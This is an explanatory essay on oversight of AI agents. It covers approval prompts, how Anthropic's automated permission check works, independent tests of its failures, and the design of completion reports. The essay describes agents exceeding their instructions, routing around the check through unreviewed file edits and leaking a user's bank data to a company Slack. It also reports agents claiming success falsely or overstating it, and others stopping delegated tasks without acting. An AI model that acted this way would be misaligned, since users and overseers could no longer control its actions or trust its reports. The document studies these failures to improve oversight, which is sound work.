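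In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, agents acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

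According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99.8% if one action in 500 were harmful, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. We learn more from how users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Of these rules, Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

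Yan's participants, who wrote rules for a day with only 18 actions, mostly chose "ask". The two groups differ in many ways, but the number of prompts is a plausible reason so many developers chose "allow".

Claude Code can list the steps it proposes before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A plan shows what the steps are for before the work starts, so the user has something to disagree with. In the inbox example, the user would be much more likely to notice the deletion in the plan "archive 380 newsletters, delete the thread with your former landlord, reply to two people" than in the 213th prompt of the day.

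But users also reject plans as the normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure vigilance. Nobody tested whether users would find a dangerous step hidden in these plans. A plan also can't cover everything the assistant will encounter. Still, reviewing plans seems to engage people, yet some products have dropped it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older version of its browser assistant can draft a plan for the user to approve, naming the websites it will visit. The newer version starts without a plan and uses the automated check by default.

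### Paid testers against the automated check

To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the check.

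| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers to begin with. But testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main reason they missed them. Some may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or may not have understood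 the commands. They also had little reason to worry in a test environment, and people would probably look harder if their own files were at risk.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

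This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that agreed to share data. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. Anthropic's article does not give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

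Anthropic sells the product, so it benefits if people trust the check. It also reports good results from adversarial tests, but those concern attackers more than an assistant's ordinary mistakes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

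### How the check decides

In Claude Code, a proposed action goes through these steps, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A "never" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode ignores very broad "allow" rules, because they would let almost any command skip the check.
2. Actions that only read information run without review, and so do most file edits inside the project folder.
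3. Nearly everything else goes to a second language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It first gives a quick verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick verdict is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. The action runs, or the assistant learns that the check has blocked it and usually which rule it broke.

The checking model receives the user's messages, her standing instructions and most of the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the assistant could otherwise persuade the checking model to make a bad decision, and that hostile text on a web page could reach it. But the checking model may then lack the information to identify what an action refers to. If the user says "cancel my job" and the assistant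 cancels job abc123, the checking model can't determine whether the assistant looked up that ID or made it up.

By default, the check blocks many actions, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass-deleting cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside destinations. The user can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Such approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs new approval. No instruction lifts the "hard deny" rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside.

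When the check blocks an action, the assistant should look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user. The user can also see the blocked action in a list and let the assistant try it again. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The automated check can't replace those questions, because it can't supply missing information, such as which of two lunch appointments is out of date.

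Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The check also let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push.

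### Independent tests with vague requests

Two research groups have tested the check on requests that leave the user's limits unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old files and code branches, cancel jobs or restart services. Each task included both permitted targets and similar ones that the assistant was supposed to leave alone. The version of auto mode available in April let through 81% of the unsafe actions.

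Part of the problem was that 37% of the actions that changed something never reached the checking model. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it sometimes edited the file that listed the items, and edits inside the project folder don't need review. Of the actions it did check, the model allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work rather than a test designed to be ambiguous.

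Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer software. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 permitted ones (37%). It therefore blocked out-of-scope actions only slightly more often than permitted ones (46% against 37%), and the difference could be due to chance. The equivalent checks in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved a larger share of out-of-scope actions, 78 of 84 (93%) and 28 of 35 (80%) respectively.

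The checks often lacked the information needed to reach the right answer. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the assistant had read. In one task, the user asks the assistant to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only her own, but the assistant proposes to delete a colleague's.

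Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the assistant could delete, and submitted the same actions again. The share of forbidden actions that Claude Code's check approved fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions that it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those above because the check gave different verdicts when it judged the same actions again.) A stronger checking model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the original requests fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to do the second-stage review and the software treated each refusal as a block.

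Clear limits helped the assistants too. When all three products ran the 128 tasks again with the added sentences, none proposed a forbidden action. But Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A user writing her own limits would probably forget some.

The automated check in Codex sometimes approved actions even when a clearly stated limit forbade them. It rates how well the user has authorized an action separately from how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorization and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale, so the check was treating limited harm as a substitute for permission.

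Neither group asked people to judge the same actions, so their results don't show that human reviewers would do better. But a user has an advantage over the paid testers and the automated check because she knows what she meant but didn't say. If she reads a prompt that names the colleague whose files the assistant is about to delete, she can tell at once that this isn't what she meant.

### From commands to emails

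In October, Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most of its apps, including those that people use for email and calendars. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its assistant for work beyond coding, says that in auto mode, a tool the user has set to "Needs approval" runs without asking her unless an automated check flags the action. A tool set to "Always allow" runs without the check, unless the tool's maker has marked it as destructive. The guide warns that the check "can miss risky actions".

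The case for replacing prompts is weaker for personal assistants than for programming. An assistant that handles email may need far fewer approvals, and "send this message to Anna" is easier to understand than a shell command. Yan's participants, who saw only a few prompts in plain language, blocked overreach at a much higher rate than the testers blocked dangerous commands. However, refusing unnecessary travel insurance is a different task from spotting a dangerous command.

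A check for destructive actions may also overlook an unwanted email. Suppose the assistant answers the former landlord and accepts half the deposit. The message deletes nothing, contains no secrets and goes to somebody the user already writes to. Claude Code's rules do cover some messages, such as those with sensitive details the user hasn't authorized for that recipient, but this one is unwanted because she didn't want to settle. If the check in the apps receives the same information as the one in Claude Code, it can't read the landlord's email either.

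In its comparison of real sessions, Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level it illustrates with deleting rows from a company's live database. An email that loses one person half her deposit would probably score much lower, so such a mistake would barely affect the results.

Some of Anthropic's customers make an exception for messages. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. He doesn't want Claude "to just act on my behalf when I'm communicating with another person". An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work.

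Anthropic, too, still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. For personal use, its *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, as with messages and purchases. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, even in auto mode, but this protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the user's computer by clicking and typing.

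Other companies have kept the prompts. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work assistant asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. A user who reads the prompt would catch the email to the landlord, but the assistant also asks about every calendar entry, which encourages users to click yes out of habit.

Claude's users can combine the two approaches with a setting called "Always ask", which Anthropic is introducing gradually. It prompts the user each time before Claude uses a particular tool, such as the one that sends email, while auto mode handles the rest. The user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool, so if she approves an email without reading it, nothing else reviews it. The setting therefore suits a tool that Claude uses a few times a day better than one it uses fifty times a day.

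## What a report of completed actions should say, and when

When an automated check replaces approval prompts, most actions are finished before the user hears about them, so her chance of correcting one depends on the completion report.

### Four conditions

Suppose the user has a standing rule that lets the assistant move her personal appointments when they clash with work. On Monday at 10 am, the assistant finds that her dental appointment on Thursday overlaps with a meeting, and moves it to the following Monday through the practice's booking page. The rule covers this, but she has a toothache and would rather miss the meeting. The practice accepts changes to Thursday's bookings until 2 pm on Tuesday, so she could still move the appointment back if the assistant tells her before then.

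For a report to be useful, the user has to notice it, understand it, be able to believe it, and receive it while she can still change the action. If the report goes to an activity page that she opens only at weekends, she won't see it until Saturday. If it reads "Resolved 1 scheduling conflict", she may wrongly assume that the assistant moved the meeting. If earlier reports were false, she has to check the calendar and the booking page herself, so the new report saves her no work. And if a clear and truthful report reaches her on Tuesday evening, it is too late for her to change the action.

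One failure is enough because the probabilities multiply. In the earlier calculation, d was the probability that the user notices an error in time to undo it. If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, d is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If only 10% of reports arrive in time, d falls to about 0.07, and better wording can hardly raise it.

### What to include

A poor report of the dentist's appointment might read:

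> All done! I resolved a scheduling conflict, and your week is looking much better.

A good one takes longer to read:

> I moved your dentist appointment from Thursday 2 pm to next Monday 9:30 am because it overlapped with the budget meeting. Your rule "move personal appointments that clash with work" allows this. I did it today because the practice accepts changes to Thursday appointments only until 2 pm tomorrow. I left your two lunch entries alone, since I don't know which one is right. The practice has the new time, and your colleagues can see that you are busy on Monday morning. You can undo this until 2 pm tomorrow, unless someone else books the old slot first.

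It contains six pieces of information:

1. What changed, with the old state next to the new one. Without the old time, the user can't tell what she has lost.
2. On whose instruction the assistant acted. If a standing rule led to the mistake, she can correct the rule as well as the appointment. If the instruction came from a stranger's email, she needs to know that even more.
3. Why the assistant acted now. A deadline is a good reason not to wait for her, and if there was none, she may want it to wait next time.
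4. What it left undone. A user who reads "all done" will not look at the lunches again.
5. Who else can see the change. Once the practice has the new time, restoring the old calendar entry is not enough.
6. How to reverse the action, and until when.

A test from agency law can be used for anything not on this list. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent who wants the principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must disclose all material facts. These include facts that the agent should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. By this test, a report would include a dentist's fee for late changes but could omit the name of the software that made the change.

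An agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated she doesn't want to know. An assistant needs a similar exception. If the good report takes 20 seconds to read, reading 200 a day would take more than an hour. For routine actions, one line can cover a whole group, such as "Archived 38 newsletters from senders you never open", with a link to the list and a button that restores them all. The full report is for actions that affect other people, have a deadline or depart from the usual pattern.

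Reports tend to cover what an assistant changed, but a user may also want to know what it read. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Grok Bot by NewCore, which sells access controls for AI agents. Over five days, two bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to services such as email and calendars while nobody was talking to them. None of the requests appeared in the bots' chat history, and one employee had turned down the offer of a morning check-in four times. The bots obtained no data, because NewCore's software held every request for approval and nobody approved any. xAI, which makes Grok Bot, told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature, and has since added a setting to turn them off. A line such as "Checked your inbox six times overnight and changed nothing" would at least have shown the employees that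 the feature was on.

### Immediate notices and digests

Whether a report can wait depends on how long the user has to reverse the action. The report can go into a digest, a single message that covers many actions, if she is likely to read it in time to respond. Otherwise the assistant should notify her at once.

Suppose digests arrive at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm. If an action happens at a random time of day, the next digest arrives an average of 4.5 hours later, and up to 12 hours later overnight. If the user has only one hour to reverse each action, the digest arrives in time for just one action in eight.

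The assistant should report moving the dentist's appointment immediately, because another patient could take the old slot within minutes. Monday's 3 pm digest could be too late, even though it comes before the appointment's deadline of Tuesday at 2 pm. If the user has only a few seconds to reverse an action, even an immediate notice is too slow unless she happens to be looking at the screen, so the assistant should ask first or use a longer hold window.

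The assistant can also time its actions to suit the digest. If a shop allows free cancellation for four hours and the user reads the digest at 3 pm, she will learn of an order placed at 9:10 am too late to cancel it for free. Placing the order at 2:50 pm instead gives her nearly the full four hours to cancel.

The best evidence for digests comes from ordinary phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019), 237 smartphone owners in India installed an app that controlled when their notifications appeared. After a week of normal use, the app delivered them as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or not at all for two weeks, with participants assigned at random. They could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening they rated their day from 1 to 7, with these average results:

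| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Felt productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Felt stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

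Receiving notifications in three batches a day improved concentration, productivity and stress by about half a standard deviation compared with normal delivery. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who received no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they were more anxious and didn't concentrate significantly better. An assistant that reports nothing unless asked might therefore make its user more anxious without improving her concentration.

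Three batches also made people worry more about missing something important, by 0.68 standard deviations, although they could check at any time. The app held back all notifications alike, and Fitz and colleagues point out that some matter more than others. An assistant that sends urgent reports at once and batches the rest might avoid much of this worry, provided the user trusts it to recognise what is urgent, but the experiment didn't test this.

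The results have other weaknesses. Fitz and colleagues excluded 108 people who had completed too few surveys, and they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the notifications presumably came from other people and ordinary apps, and nobody measured whether batching made users better or worse at catching mistakes. A digest may be easier to concentrate on than scattered notices, but one wrong action listed among 40 right ones can be easy to miss, so the digest should list exceptions and approaching deadlines first.

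More recently, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 people judged written scenarios about assistants that start work without a request. When correct help competed with what they were doing, for example by using up an AI allowance they needed for a job application, they accepted it in only 26.7% of cases. When the assistant did the work overnight and presented it in the morning, they accepted it in 97.8% of cases, even though it needed correcting. When immediate help would have taken only ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, they still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of cases.

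One participant preferred immediate help because they could correct the assistant if it went wrong. Users lose that chance when the assistant works overnight, and by the time they read the morning digest, it may have built six hours of work on a misunderstanding. Drafts and research are better suited to overnight work than bookings, since the user can throw away a bad draft.

### A report in place of a question

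Oh and colleagues also tested what happens when an assistant reports an action it should have asked about. In one scenario, a user who takes a language class tells the assistant always to get her confirmation before adding a review session or reminder to her calendar. On the second day, it proposes a session, waits for her approval and adds it. On the fourth, after she has repeated the instruction, it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then tells her exactly what it added and that it changed nothing else. The slot is free and the details are correct.

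Participants read four such week-long logs, imagining themselves as the user, and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 at three points. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when the assistant switched away from the degree of initiative the user had asked for, and rose by 1.27 when it switched back. These averages cover all such switches in the study, including the one in the calendar scenario. When an assistant followed the user's preference, departed from it and then followed it again, average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated its last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

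One participant saw no major harm but lost trust because the assistant "handled things differently from what was requested". This reaction is sensible because the user had given a clear instruction twice, and an assistant that ignores it over a free evening slot may also ignore it over a payment. The assistant's report was accurate but left out the most important fact, that she had told it to ask first. Admitting this would at least have shown her that the assistant still had her instruction, though nobody tested whether it would have reduced the loss of trust.

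The study can't show how much the report helped, because participants never saw a version in which the assistant acted without reporting it. They were also reading about someone else's week, and most were university students familiar with language models. The assistant took only one correct action after the lapse, which gave it little chance to rebuild trust, so the lasting damage could be smaller than a full point.

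Asking too often also annoyed people. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to. But participants minded needless asking less than acting without required approval. In another part of the study, participants chose between an assistant that followed the user's wishes about asking but made small mistakes in the content, and one that ignored those wishes but got the content right. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the assistant that asked, despite its mistakes. When the user had fully delegated the task, only 15.0% went to the assistant that acted without asking but made mistakes.

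Current agents often misjudge how much initiative a user wants. Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three agent frameworks (23 combinations in all), on ten simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days. For each task, a simulated user wanted the agent either to suggest something or to carry it out. The agents' choices matched that preference in 36% to 54% of tasks, depending on the combination, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best. More reasoning made little difference, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51% to 54% at most.

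Much of the mismatch was on the cautious side. In 77% of the tasks that the user had delegated fully, the agent ended without a valid attempt to act, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. Some of these failures probably occurred because weak models couldn't use the tools properly. Whatever the cause, a report must include what the assistant didn't do, because a user who has delegated a task and hears nothing will probably assume that it is finished.

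Developers may miss this problem if they use other models to grade their assistants. In these simulations, the two models that rated trust gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability, although it showed the level of initiative the user preferred in only 52% of tasks. The human participants penalised such mismatches much more heavily than the models did.

### Does silence count as consent?

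Suppose the assistant reports that it moved the user's dentist appointment, and she reads the report but doesn't reply. The assistant could conclude that she approves, or only that she hasn't objected yet.

Agency law has long dealt with a similar question. If an agent acts without authority, the principal can later accept the act as binding, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, discusses in *Ratification* when a principal's silence counts as acceptance. The law concerns human agents and what their principals owe to third parties, so it doesn't settle how an assistant should behave, but the arguments apply quite well to assistants too.

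One argument for counting silence as approval is that other people need to know whether the agent's commitment will hold. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether a deal turns out well before deciding whether to be bound by it. Meanwhile, the other party may be turning down other offers. If an assistant has accepted a dinner invitation for its user and she has read the report, the host shouldn't have to wait until Saturday evening to learn whether she is coming. Silence can also have a clear meaning if the principal has dealt with the same people in this way before, or if she keeps the benefit of what the agent did. In *Khaghan v Mehdizadeh*, a New York State court held that a trustee had ratified a sale by texting "great news on the sale", accepting the proceeds and raising no objection.

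Requiring a reply to every reported action would also make the user answer approval prompts again, just later in the day.

The argument against inferring approval from silence is that the user may not know enough. *King v. Rea*, an 1889 Colorado Supreme Court case, allows the inference only if the person fully understood the circumstances and had an opportunity to act or speak. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. A user who hasn't opened the digest meets neither standard, and one who has skimmed it probably doesn't either.

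Keeping a benefit can also be a misleading sign of approval. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had accepted the settlement. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification without looking further into the facts. Likewise, a user who goes to the dentist on the new date may want her tooth fixed without approving of the change.

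How much an assistant can infer from a user's silence depends on how often she objects to actions she doesn't want. Suppose she wants 90% of its actions and objects to 80% of the others after reading the report. If she stays silent about an action, the probability that she wanted it rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. If she objects to only 13.6% of unwanted actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, the probability rises only to 91%, so her silence gives the assistant almost no information.

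The law and good design may differ on whether silence about past actions should authorize similar ones in the future. Under the restatement, as DeMott explains, a principal who knows of an agent's earlier actions and doesn't object may give the agent reason to believe that it has authority for similar ones. That makes sense for a human agent who does a few deals a month for a principal who follows them. But an assistant that takes 200 actions a day could gain a great deal of authority this way from a user who was just too busy to object.

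If the user doesn't respond to a report, a reasonable compromise is to treat the action as settled without taking the silence as permission to repeat it. Once the time for reversing a moved appointment has passed, the new appointment stands and the practice can rely on it. If no rule allowed the move, the assistant should ask before moving another appointment, for example by writing in the digest, "I moved two appointments this month. May I keep doing this when they clash with work?" The user's answer would then be specific and informed, as DeMott says consent to an unauthorized act must be. If the assistant knows that it broke an instruction, it should ask the user for an explicit decision to keep or undo the action.

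The user can also decide in advance what her silence will mean. She might tell the assistant to propose a grocery order every Friday and place it unless she objects by 6 pm. She has then consented by giving the instruction, and the assistant only has to make sure that the proposal reaches her.

### Reports that reach the wrong people

Sending a report is itself an action, and it can go wrong. In October 2026, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name in his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The post also broke down his expenses, including the drains for a home gym he was building. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's exchange with the agent, which ran on Grok Bot. When Mac confronted it, the agent accepted the blame and offered to delete the post if it was still up.

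Heaton summarises Business Insider's account of how this happened. Mac had set up a personal "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his own accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it instead posted the report in a company channel called "Exec-team". Mac learned of the mistake from his head of product, who thought he had meant to post the company's balance.

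Mac had connected his work Slack to one agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents' use of a single cloud computer. Read-only access protected Mac's money because the agent couldn't make payments, but it didn't limit where the agent could send what it had read. Deleting the post couldn't undo the leak because his colleagues had already seen the figures. Mac afterwards disconnected everything, including his calendars and payment services.

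The user's instruction to report only to him could not have been clearer, so the fix has to be in the software. The user should choose the destination for reports once, and the software should store its exact identifier so that the model never has to pick between two similar names. An agent that reads bank accounts should not be connected to a workplace chat. If the agent needs to send a report anywhere other than the chosen destination, the software should treat the report as a message and apply the user's rule for messages.

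*A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, describes a workplace case from March 2026. A Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had asked on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without authorization. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours, employees had unauthorized access to systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta said that nobody had misused any user data. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer could have checked it before anyone else saw it.

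Some details that make a report useful are private, and others may see them if the user shares the report or a notification appears on a locked phone or during a video call. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) describes a screenshot of a purchase by Grok, shared on X, that appeared to reveal an email address, postal addresses and partial payment details. The notification for such a purchase could read "Order placed, free to cancel until 6 pm", with the address and card details visible only after the user unlocks the phone and opens the full report.

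## Whether the assistant's reports are true

A timely, clear report to the right person can still be false. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had an agent schedule a meeting with two participants on a calendar service that had just renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". The agent used the old name, which had worked on an earlier task. The service accepted the request, ignored the field it didn't recognise and saved a meeting with no participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting successfully.

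### Why the assistant's own account is weak evidence

The agent based that report on the same mistaken assumption that had spoiled the request. Completion reports generally have this weakness, because the model that may have made the error also describes the result. *Notarized Agents* (2026) adds that if an attack or a bug makes an agent misbehave, the agent's record of its actions becomes unreliable too.

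More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an assistant's reports more accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task that failed. Of eight models in customer-service tests, the worst was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which its developer trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

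Training may add to the problem. If a second model scores an agent's work and favours reports that make the work sound finished, the agent can learn to write such reports. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Confident wording made the judges rate a run as more complete, regardless of what the agent had done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. They also cite a test in which persuasive but empty answers won less than 1% of comparisons, so some scoring models are harder to fool. Training of this kind is a plausible cause of overstated reports, but these cases don't show how much it contributes.

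### How often coding agents misreport their work

The most detailed measurements come from programming, because the record of a coding session often shows what the agent did. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

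To see what goes wrong, they classified a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when part of the page still had the old controls |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 to-do files, when there were 10 |
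| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A healthy status for an older version, credited to a new fix |

One case of overstated success involved a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project:

1. The pull request conflicted with other changes, and the user wanted the agent to update it.
2. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed.
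3. It uploaded the result and reported "Done."
4. The upload had gone to the main project, but the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so nothing in it had changed.
5. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
6. The agent tried a second upload, which also missed, and then found the mistake. It sent the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

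The merge, the tests and the upload all happened, so the report was wrong only about whether they had achieved what the user wanted. A personal assistant could make the same mistake by filling in a form correctly and sending it to the wrong office.

Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). The agent time excludes the time users spent reading and replying, but includes work that the agent should have finished earlier, such as the correct upload.

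The 37% figure counts any unfaithful claim, however minor, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and may not be typical. The 69.3% figure needs more caution, because it covers only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users soon notice when a fix doesn't work, but they may never notice that an explanation is wrong.

The challenged claims came from an earlier study of 20,574 coding sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected an agent or objected to its work. These episodes became less common between 2024 and 2026, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew.

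### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work that preceded the report, but not the user's later objections. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the record, and gives a verdict with the relevant excerpt.

On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, the detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms for both faithful and unfaithful claims, while the simple question scored 80.42%. These figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful and that the detector missed about 60 of them and raised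 about 40 false alarms.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". The detector found that the list loaded more entries only when somebody pressed a button, which the simple question had not revealed. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a claim about a file that an installation normally creates, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim.

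The detector can't go beyond the record, so it can call a claim unsupported but can't find out whether the claim is true.

### How reports drift towards the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, so their reports can also be compared with their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, action logs and reports from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. But it leaves the user with little idea of how the agent reached its result.

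To measure drift, they reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a program. Let R be the report, P the plan and L the log. LCS(R, P) is the number of steps in the longest series that appears in the same order in both R and P, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. The index is

[LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but rereads the file instead of running the tests. If it reports the three planned steps, all three match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 1/3.

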